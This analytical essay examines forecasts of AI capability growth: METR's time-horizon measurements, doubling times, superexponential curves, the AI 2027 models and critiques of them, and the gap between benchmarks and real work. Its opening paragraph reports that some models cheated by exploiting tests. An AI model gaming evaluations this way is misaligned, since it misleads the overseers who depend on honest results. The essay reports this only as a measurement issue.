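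METR's reviewers decide how to score runs in which the model cheated by exploiting the test. Counting such a run as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success rewards cheating. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks under the strict rule and 60% under the lenient one. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, and the lenient rule raises them equally at every length, the model's 50% horizon would rise from 60 minutes to 96. At 3.6 months per doubling, that equals about two and a half months of progress. The choice of rule would hardly affect the trend if all models cheated equally often, but if newer models cheat more, the lenient rule gives a shorter doubling time.

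In version 1.1, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in version 1.0. Across the whole set, 29% of tasks have no valid timing. For those, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time taken by someone who checked the task.

Random errors in these estimates have little effect on the long-run trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. An error confined to the longest tasks is more serious because, as METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out, it could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. If people really needed only half the estimated time for the long tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would fall from 12 hours to about six, while that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which depends mainly on shorter tasks, would stay at an hour. The doubling time between those two models would then be 4.4 months instead of 3.2.

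METR could also be underestimating horizons and how fast they grow. It ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler found that including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. That would mostly shift the whole trend line up rather than make it steeper, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's better testers had taken on the harder tasks. If they did, METR's lengths for the long tasks are shorter than an average tester would need, and horizons are growing faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

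The human completion times are the weakest part of the newest trend. According to Faisal, METR's times for the November tasks are mostly estimates, so the 3.6-month figure depends more on experts' guesses than the older figures did.

### Why frontier models are getting harder to measure

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails a good share of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and the best models now solve most of those. The estimates for these models therefore depend on a few results on long tasks, which is why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

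Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. Timing a single work-month task over four attempts would take 668 hours of skilled labour, and some attempts would fail. Estimating the length is quick but introduces the errors just described. Testing each model takes METR at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and reviewers have to read suspicious runs. By August 2026, METR still had no time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

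The 16-hour limit also affects the trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows METR's rule of leaving models with longer 50% horizons out of the fit. The rule excludes unreliable measurements, but it also makes growth look slower than it is, because near the limit the fit keeps low measurements and drops high ones. For example, if two models both have a true horizon of 16 hours but are measured at 13 and 20, the fit includes only the first. The rule also means that the trend line for the older tasks would not have shown a slowdown or a further acceleration after the spring of 2026.

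METR has had to use other evidence to assess Anthropic's models. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a quick test on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. Partly using information from Anthropic, METR judged the model to be roughly on trend. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests itself. METR (2026) then called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based primarily on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on reports from Anthropic's staff.

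These judgements are informed, but they don't give forecasters a number to plot. They also depend on the company whose model METR is assessing. Open-ended tasks that require judgement are even harder to turn into a trend, as METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the magazine's report.

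### Will the faster rate last?

Some forecasters argued in early 2026 that the boost to time horizons was temporary, and expected a return to the seven-month trend in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning used a small share of the compute for training the first reasoning models, so companies could increase it very quickly without needing much more compute overall. Hypothetically, raising its share from 1% to 50% would increase it fifty-fold, on top of any growth in total training compute. Once its share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

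The boost, if there was one, was also mainly in the kind of work METR measures, where a computer can check the result. The faster rate could be real for METR's tasks but overstate progress in other work. Epoch AI cautions that its own capability measures could overstate it too.

Greenblatt's review of 2025 is some evidence against a single big boost. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might raise the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Companies did increase it a great deal, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours, and progress that year involved no very large jumps. Any contribution from reinforcement learning seems to have come gradually, so it is hard to tell from the curve how much of the boost is left.

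The best evidence that the faster rate will last is that it has lasted since the start of 2024. Nearly three years later, METR's November estimate put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with no return to seven. One-time gains can also sustain a fast trend if new ones arrive before the old ones run out. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, so better pretraining may have started to contribute as the easy gains from reinforcement learning shrank.

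AI's help with research could also produce lasting growth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of that increase is probably due to AI doing research. This effect would strengthen as models improve, whereas a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning has to end. But the finding concerns one company and a capability index, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Time horizons for the frontier as a whole show no comparable acceleration.

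The prediction of an early slowdown looks weaker than it did in January. It has not failed yet, because it covers the period through the end of 2027. The evidence against it for 2026 also comes from tasks whose lengths METR mostly had to estimate. A forecast for mid-2027 can reasonably use the recent rate, but extending that rate to 2030 assumes new sources of growth that nobody has measured.

A temporary boost would still bring later dates forward. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for two years, instead of every seven, they would end up about nine times as long as on the old trend. A ninefold increase takes almost two years at the slower rate, so even if growth then returned to seven months per doubling, every later target would arrive almost two years earlier.

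New measurements will take a while to settle the dispute. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach about 400 hours a year later if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 130 hours if it doubled every seven months. These results differ by a factor of three, but METR's error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. Measuring one model would therefore not be enough to tell which rate is right. METR would need results from several models on tasks that take people weeks, and more accurate estimates of how long those tasks take than it has now.

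## Whether growth is exponential or faster

The dates calculated so far assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before, unless the forecaster manually changes the rate. Superexponential growth barely affects the date of a target a few doublings away, but for a distant target it can affect the date more than the doubling time does.

### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

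Suppose the next doubling takes D months and every later one takes a fraction r of the time of its predecessor. The doublings then take D, rD, r²D and so on, which add up to

time for n doublings = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so even infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

time to an infinite horizon = D / (1 − r)

With D = 4.3 months and r = 0.9, this is 43 months. The 7.4 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a work-year take about 23 months instead of 32. As a curve over time, with t in months, the same growth is

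horizon = starting horizon / (1 − t/43)^6.6

The bracketed term reaches zero at 43 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same day whether it starts at one second or 12 hours.

The table uses the earlier starting point of 12 hours in February 2026 and 4.3 months for the next doubling. Only r changes.

| r | Work-month | Work-year | 100 work-years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
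| 1.1 (each doubling slower) | August 2027 | October 2029 | February 2036 | never |
| 1 (exponential) | June 2027 | September 2028 | February 2031 | never |
| 0.95 | May 2027 | May 2028 | October 2029 | April 2033 |
| 0.92 | April 2027 | February 2028 | March 2029 | July 2030 |
| 0.9 | April 2027 | January 2028 | November 2028 | September 2029 |
| 0.85 | March 2027 | October 2027 | March 2028 | June 2028 |

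The dates for the work-month span five months, and the dates for 100 work-years span eight years. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the exponential date for the work-year by about three months, while lowering r from 1 to 0.9 moves it by more than eight months.

The choice of target also matters less when r is low. Going from one work-year to 100 work-years takes 29 months if growth is exponential and ten months if r = 0.9.

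### The case for steepening

The main argument for superexponential growth is that METR's horizon measures AI relative to people, not on an absolute scale of difficulty. An AI that outperformed people at every length of task would succeed more than half the time on tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI will exist one day, growth must be faster than exponential at some point before then. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, calls this a good argument.

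It also fits how AI agents fail today. The AI Futures Project points out that people usually do better on a hard task if they get more time, but an AI working beyond its horizon stops improving. If an AI kept improving with more time, as people do, there would be no reason to expect it to fail at a particular task length.

It is less clear whether METR's measurements would ever show an infinite horizon. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), host Daniel Filan raised a problem with timing only successful human attempts. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour. An AI that succeeds at 30% of such tasks would have a 50% horizon below one hour, even though it is far better at them than people in general. His guest, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, prefers a definition in which the person always finishes eventually.

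The argument also doesn't establish when growth would become faster than exponential, since it could stay exponential for decades and steepen only at the end. Lifland considers such a sudden change unlikely and expects an AI's success rate to start falling less steeply with task length well before the horizon becomes infinite. In the interview, published in August 2026, Lifland said this did not seem to be happening yet. The unusually wide gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons may be an early sign of this flattening, unless the gap is an artefact of the fit.

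Lifland also argues that moving from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks means learning many unrelated things, whereas moving from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks mostly means getting a little better at planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, and an AI uses them many times within each task. Lifland admits that this argument is hard to state rigorously.

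Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake every ten hours on average and catches 90% of them, so that one gets through every 100 hours. Catching 95% doubles this interval to 200 hours, catching 97.5% doubles it again, and catching 100% makes it infinite. If the share caught rises by the same number of percentage points each year, each doubling takes half as long as the last. But if the share missed halves each year, the interval doubles each year, which is exponential growth. Better error correction therefore makes growth faster than exponential only if the share missed falls by a growing proportion each year, and nobody has measured whether it does.

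Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that growth has already begun to steepen on software tasks whose results are easy to check. On these tasks, an AI can write tests, find its errors and keep trying, so poor judgement matters less. On many other tasks, it has trouble recognising its own mistakes. If this is right, horizons could grow superexponentially on tasks like METR's well before they do in most real work.

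Progress could also speed up because AI does more of the research. Each doubling would then take less calendar time even if long tasks were no easier to master than short ones, so forecasters model this effect separately.

### The case for constant or slowing growth

Long tasks may need skills that short ones don't. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argues that an amateur can get through a week-long programming job by following tutorials, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. There is also much more training material for short tasks. People learn while working on a long project, whereas an AI might need new training to do the same. Any of these differences could make later doublings harder, which would mean an r above 1.

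titotal has also asked what could cause the very fast doublings near the end of a superexponential curve. With the central settings of the *AI 2027* model, the horizon grows from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Compute, data and staff would hardly change in that time. This is a good reason not to take the last part of the curve literally. It is weaker evidence against steepening as such, because a small improvement in ability can produce a huge change in the horizon. In the example above, going from 99.9% of mistakes caught to 99.99% multiplies the interval by ten.

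The measurements so far provide little evidence of strong steepening. The doubling time fell in 2024, but Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a temporary boost from reinforcement learning is a more likely explanation than the start of superexponential growth. Progress on other benchmarks also sped up, and the argument about infinite horizons does not apply to them.

The data since then allow a rough check. At METR's average of 3.6 months, the horizon doubled about nine times between the start of 2024 and autumn 2026. If r had been 0.9 throughout, the doubling time would have fallen from 5.3 months to about two. The rough figures for 2026 are between 3.3 and 4.2 months, so growth does not seem to have steepened that much. An r of 0.95 would have reduced the doubling time to 2.8 months, which is harder to rule out with so few measurements. Lifland expects substantial steepening only when horizons reach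 weeks or months, so the data so far are compatible with faster-than-exponential growth later.

Some researchers doubt that growth is even exponential. In a preprint dated 5 February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged METR's claim that it is. Time horizons have grown roughly eightfold since then. Growth may still level off, but it had not begun to when they wrote.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

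The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 shows how these views become dates. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding in AI research much faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. They built two models. The simpler one extends METR's trend:

- It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
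- The first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. This is a compromise between the seven-month trend since 2019 and faster recent ones.
- Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth 45% each, and slowing growth 10%. Nikola Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9), and in the slowing case 10% more (r = 1.1).
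- The target is an 80% horizon of ten work-years for Lifland and 1.5 work-months for Jurkovic.

The model then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI internally than they have released. It also includes AI speeding up research along the way. Most of these inputs are drawn at random from their ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of dates.

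Without those adjustments, the formula gives the time to each target at the central values:

| Curve | 1.5 work-months (9.9 doublings) | 10 work-years (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 29 months | 37 months |
| r = 1 | 45 months | 73 months |
| r = 1.1 | 71 months | 168 months |

Lifland's target is more than 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but on the superexponential curve the difference adds only eight months. This helps explain why both got a median of 2027 from the model.

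Lifland put more weight on the other model. It forecasts when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and work without automatic feedback. Lifland's median from this model was December 2028, and the overall forecast, which also allowed for factors outside both models, was 2030.

An update in May 2025 moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of the delay came from better modeling of diminishing returns in research. Another five months came from no longer fixing the shape of the curve at the outset. Instead, the chance that the curve begins to steepen now rises as the horizon gets longer.

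### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code, calling the model bad. Lifland and colleagues rejected that verdict and most of the criticisms, but admitted several errors and paid titotal a $500 bounty.

titotal's central complaint was that the superexponential curve had very little support. The original forecast had argued, for example, that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them. GPT-4 reportedly waited seven months and Grok 3 only one. titotal showed that this points the other way. Correcting for the delays moves older models further back in time, so recent progress looks slower. Lifland and Jurkovic have since marked the argument as mistaken. Lifland also agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence, since it could equally be a one-time bump or a new, faster exponential.

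The two sides continued to disagree about the conceptual arguments. In April the forecasters had mentioned infinite horizons only in a footnote, where they doubted that METR's measure would ever reach them. titotal rejected the idea altogether, arguing that an AI that could do a thousand-year task would have to be a superintelligence. The forecasters replied that the AI also gets a thousand years, or a proportionate share, so it only has to match what a person could do in that time. Lifland admitted that the original reasoning had been underdeveloped, but concluded that 45% had been too low a probability for superexponential growth. By 2026 he put it at about 90%, as he told AXRP. The reply answers titotal's objection to infinite horizons, but it gives no reason to assume that each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last rather than 0.98 times, and the forecast date depends on that choice.

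titotal also objected that the starting horizon hardly matters. A Reddit user had changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland and colleagues replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In their view the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so the whole curve should move to later dates. With r = 0.9, an AI at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling. This is consistent, but it means that a forecaster can't correct the starting horizon alone. If METR revised today's horizons down by half, the current doubling time would have to be reconsidered too, even if the measured slope stayed the same.

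The original simulation set r to exactly 0.9 in every superexponential run, although r was one of its most influential inputs. The May update gave r a range, which moved the median by only about a month. The median can stay nearly the same even when individual runs change a lot, since runs with a lower r finish earlier and runs with a higher r finish later. The forecasters also thought it was reasonable to include uncertainty about the starting horizon, but expected it to have little effect.

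titotal then ran the model backwards to see if it reproduced the past. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. The cause was a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code made AI speed up research 3.06-fold, when Lifland had intended 1.87-fold. Fixing it moved the median back by nine months. The superexponential curve then fitted past horizons fairly well, but the forecasters said that this was largely luck, as they hadn't tested it before publishing. titotal also pointed out that the "exponential" case was superexponential in calendar time once the research speed-up applied, and they clarified the text.

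Some of the criticism concerned presentation. A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed a curve that neither model had produced, and its caption described each doubling as 15% easier instead of 10%. Two of the scenario's authors later shared the graph as a comparison with new results. Lifland and colleagues apologised and added real model runs to it. They argued that the mistake had weakened their case, because the model's central path was lower in 2025 and the new results would have looked better against it. titotal also found that the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation, which used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. Lifland's team changed the text to make this clear and later dropped RE-Bench.

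The most general objection was that the data can't settle the shape. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible if one accepts some argument for ignoring part of the data:

| Curve | 1.5 work-months at 80% | 10 work-years at 80% |
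|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The forecasters liked this part of the critique and agreed that many lines fit, but argued that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but it adds no support for the superexponential curve. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The two fastest curves have since failed, because the best models of autumn 2026 reportedly handle tasks of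 about a work week, well short of either target.

Together, the corrections, including some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced both models with the one described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which has three stages. In the first, coding improves until the Automated Coder (AC) arrives. In the second, AI develops research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, it improves itself without needing human researchers. The time horizon directly determines only the date of the AC.

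The new model relates the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the previous one, where d is the "doubling difficulty growth factor". A d of 1 gives exponential growth, a lower d gives superexponential growth, and a higher d gives slowing growth. The earlier formula still applies, with tenfold increases in place of months.

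For example, effective compute that grows 24-fold a year increases about threefold in 4.3 months, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon's next doubling needs that much growth and d is 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after 6.2 tenfold increases. This takes 4.5 years if effective compute grows 24-fold a year and 5.7 years if it grows 12-fold. The horizon depends on effective compute in the same way in both cases, so forecasters can agree on that relationship and still disagree about the supply of chips.

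Lifland's median for d was 0.92. To set it, he wrote down how difficult various jumps in task length seemed to him, before working out what those estimates implied for d. He then chose a value that roughly matched them, giving a little weight to how well it fitted past horizons. Compared with his estimates, a constant d makes the curve steepen too much at short horizons, but he found no equally simple curve that did better. Lifland told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is one of the two biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons. The other is that people disagree wildly about how capable an AI must be to replace coders.

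The choice between exponential and faster growth has a large effect on the date. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model put the AC in 2029. Changing only the curve, to a plain exponential, delayed it to 2034. Kokotajlo then tried the exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months and got 2030. A forecaster can therefore get a date around 2030 from a faster-than-exponential curve with a slower initial rate or from an exponential at the recent rate. Combining the recent rate with a faster-than-exponential curve gives an earlier date, but risks counting the same acceleration twice if the recent rate is a result of faster-than-exponential growth. Kokotajlo was also unsure about keeping the other settings fixed, because someone who believes growth is exponential may interpret long horizons differently and choose another target.

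The shape of the curve mattered less in the *AI 2027* model. With Lifland's central settings, that model gave January 2027 for the superexponential curve and September 2028 for the exponential, a difference of 20 months. The difference was small partly because the model overestimated how much AI would speed up research, which bent both curves upwards. The new model gives December 2031 for the same milestone, and correcting that overestimate accounts for the largest part of the delay.

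The range from 2028 to 2050 that METR warns about depends on the parameter d. METR argues that there is too little data to tell how strongly the growth in horizons will eventually steepen, but does not dispute that it will.

The shape of the growth curve matters somewhat less after Kokotajlo's revisions of April 2026. Both comparisons here start from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon and assume steady growth in effective compute. With the old inputs (5.5 months per doubling and a target of three work-years), a d of 0.92 brings the target date forward by about two years compared with an exponential. With the new inputs (four months per doubling and a target of one work-year), it brings the date forward by about 13 months, from September 2029 to July 2028.

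New measurements are unlikely to narrow the range for d soon. An exponential with a 3.6-month doubling time gives a horizon of 400 hours in September 2027. Setting d to 0.92 raises that to about 530 hours, a difference smaller than METR's error bars. By September 2028 the two figures would be about 4,000 and 23,000 hours, which are easy to tell apart in principle, but METR would need tasks that take a person two to eleven years. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027, and that it might then be impossible to tell whether they were growing steadily or heading for infinity.

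## Which level counts as the milestone

A trend gives a date only once a forecaster decides which point on it counts as the milestone. METR can measure the length of tasks AI completes, but the forecaster has to judge what length would make a company willing to lose its software engineers. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains that measurement alone can't settle this because no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Doubling the time horizon may add a lot to what AI can do at one point on the scale and very little at another. Fithian found that above about 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty for AI. That supports counting doublings within METR's data, but the usual targets for an Automated Coder (AC) are far longer than METR's tasks.

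When a milestone is described in words, someone must also decide when AI has reached it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company has met its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) put the success rate at 46% for delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. A system could fit OpenAI's definition and still produce both figures. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but outsiders can't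 compare that date with any trend until the company specifies what level counts as reaching it.

### The revision of April 2026

In the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo both shortened the doubling time and lowered the 80% horizon required for AC, and the median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The date formula gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. The last column assumes each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, Lifland's median setting in the group's model.

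| Inputs | Exponential | Each doubling 8% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months, three work-years (old) | September 2031 | October 2029 |
| 4 months, three work-years | March 2030 | October 2028 |
| 5.5 months, one work-year | January 2031 | June 2029 |
| 4 months, one work-year (new) | September 2029 | July 2028 |

On the exponential, shortening the doubling time and lowering the target together bring the date forward by about 25 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for two thirds to three quarters of that, depending on which change comes first. On the steeper curve, the two changes bring the date forward by 15 months, of which the lower target contributes only about three.

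The dates in the last column are close to Kokotajlo's published medians, but this is partly coincidence. The full model doesn't follow a fixed curve, because it also simulates the growth of computing power and the help AI gives researchers. Kokotajlo also made the older forecast before Opus 4.6 existed.

Lifland's median moved about as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although he cut the doubling time only to 4.5 months and the update mentions no change to his target. Taking one month off each of twelve doublings would explain only a year of that shift, so something else must have contributed. His target may have been more distant, and the group had also added newly tested models and updated its estimate of how much AI already helps programmers.

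One reason for the shorter doubling time was the faster trend on METR's new task set. METR attributed the change to lower estimates for older models, higher estimates for recent ones, and newly tested models that continued the fast growth seen since 2024.

The lower target is less well supported. The update's only reason for it is "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". There were grounds for being impressed. Cotra pointed out at the time that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months, although the results weren't perfect. But Opus 4.6 had already raised the starting level and helped to shorten the doubling time, so one model affected all three inputs. Using a model can reveal strengths that its test score misses, so this isn't necessarily double counting. Still, if Opus 4.6 was less capable than it seemed, all three inputs are wrong in the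 same direction.

### How far benchmarks overstate real work

A target stated in hours on METR's tasks is useful only if a forecaster knows how those hours translate to a real job. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than most paid work, and in its original study AI agents did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

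Naam's ratios between benchmark and real-work horizons, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, compare the same models at 80% success. Naam also compares each company's internal data with the best model from any company, which had an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

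These ratios depend heavily on the 80% standard. Suppose 15% of the tasks that employees delegate are impossible as described. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an AI must then complete 94% of the possible ones. If success falls with task length as steeply as in METR's original paper, this alone cuts the measured 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to about two-thirds. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect AI would only just reach 80%. Naam responds in an addendum to this objection and to the possibility that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, is far ahead.

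The 46% success rate on OpenAI's delegated tasks suggests a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. The best models of autumn 2026 reportedly handle benchmark tasks of about a work week, or 40 hours, which is about 16 times as long. The tasks and perhaps the models differ, so the ratio could easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, Naam's basic point that AI's success at delegated work is far below what its benchmark horizon suggests holds up well.

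Models similarly fall short on work that requires judgement. In one of METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones.

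### What a gap does to the date

A constant ratio of 33 delays every target by about five doublings but does not change the growth rate. If the ratio is growing, real-work horizons take longer to double, and the delay is longer for more distant targets.

The table shows when AI would reach an 80% horizon of one work-year, starting in September 2026. Multiplying an internal horizon of 12 minutes by Naam's ratio of 33 gives a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model.

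| Starting 80% horizon | Doubling time | One work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 hours (inferred from benchmarks) | 4 months | mid-2029 |
| 12 minutes (internal work) | 4 months | early 2031 |
| 12 minutes (internal work) | 7 months | mid-2034 |

The constant gap costs 20 months. The slower growth rate costs another 40.

Adding even 20 months may be too much, because a forecaster may already have allowed for the gap when choosing the target. Kokotajlo requires a full work-year on METR's clean tasks, and dividing that by 33 gives about 60 hours of real work. An AI that reliably finished week-and-a-half assignments inside a company, and could split larger projects into pieces of that size, might well be enough for AC. Adding 20 months for messy work to a forecast based on Kokotajlo's target would therefore count the same difficulty twice. To use Naam's data properly, a forecaster should start from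 the internal horizon and choose a new target for it.

The argument for a constant gap is that AI seems to be improving quickly at most kinds of work, including those it does badly. METR found similar trends across different fields, which supports this. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, says that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly, and thinks AI is just a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. Naam's estimate of the current gap is close to this, since at four months per doubling, a factor of 33 is 20 months of progress and a factor of 133 is 28 months. Todd and Naam disagree mainly about whether the gap will stay the same.

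Todd's best example is a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and a model does better the closer its scores are to the experts'. If the trend since 2023 continues, AI will match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed nothing in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd also cites a test of research taste in which models design experiments and get credit for reaching a result with less compute. Progress on that test sped up around the start of 2026.

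These examples are strong evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and programming. But a benchmark can include a skill only if someone has found a way to score it, and once a score exists, companies can train on something similar. The taste test, for instance, measures compute saved. AI could be improving more slowly at work that nobody knows how to score, and these charts would not show it. Todd accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

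The evidence for a widening gap is also weak. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. But four months is only about one doubling on that trend, and employees may have been handing over harder work as the agents improved. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. Tasks that take a person three hours could therefore have been harder for AI in October than three-hour tasks were in June, which would hide some of the improvement.

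Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark it ran without giving models external tools. Companies haven't concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of setup. The result fits the idea that progress has sped up only where companies train hardest, but Epoch AI had just one year of earlier scores for comparison. METR's evaluation-design test is evidence against that idea, because newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is real progress in open-ended work, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a growth rate.

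For now, there is much better evidence that a large gap exists than that it is growing. A forecast for AC that bases its target on real work should give a later date than one that treats METR's hours as ordinary working hours, but there isn't enough data to justify replacing a four-month doubling time with a seven-month one.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they didn't know which time horizon corresponds to AC, or even whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, because its value at AC is easier to guess.

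The connection is easiest to see in a simplified case. If AI does half of the coding work instantly and people do the rest, the work takes half as long and the uplift is 2x. If AI does 95%, people need only a twentieth of the time, and the uplift is 20x. In general,

uplift − 1 = share done by AI / share left to people

This ratio is 1 at 2x uplift and 19 at 20x. When AI can do nearly everything, a company could plausibly choose to keep AI over its engineers, so a high uplift is directly linked to AC in a way that a time horizon is not.

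The formula may also explain why the forecasters expect uplift minus one, rather than uplift itself, to grow exponentially. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near 100%. If the share of work done by AI follows the standard (logistic) S-curve, the ratio on the right grows exponentially. In the group's full model, the curve approaches a level slightly above 100%, because otherwise people would always be better at some coding tasks. Uplift therefore grows faster than exponentially near AC.

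Kokotajlo's median inputs for the simple version are an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and AC at an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The table gives the results for other doubling times and target uplifts.

| Doubling time | AC at 10x | AC at 20x | AC at 32x |
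|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 5 months | December 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | June 2028 | February 2029 | July 2029 |

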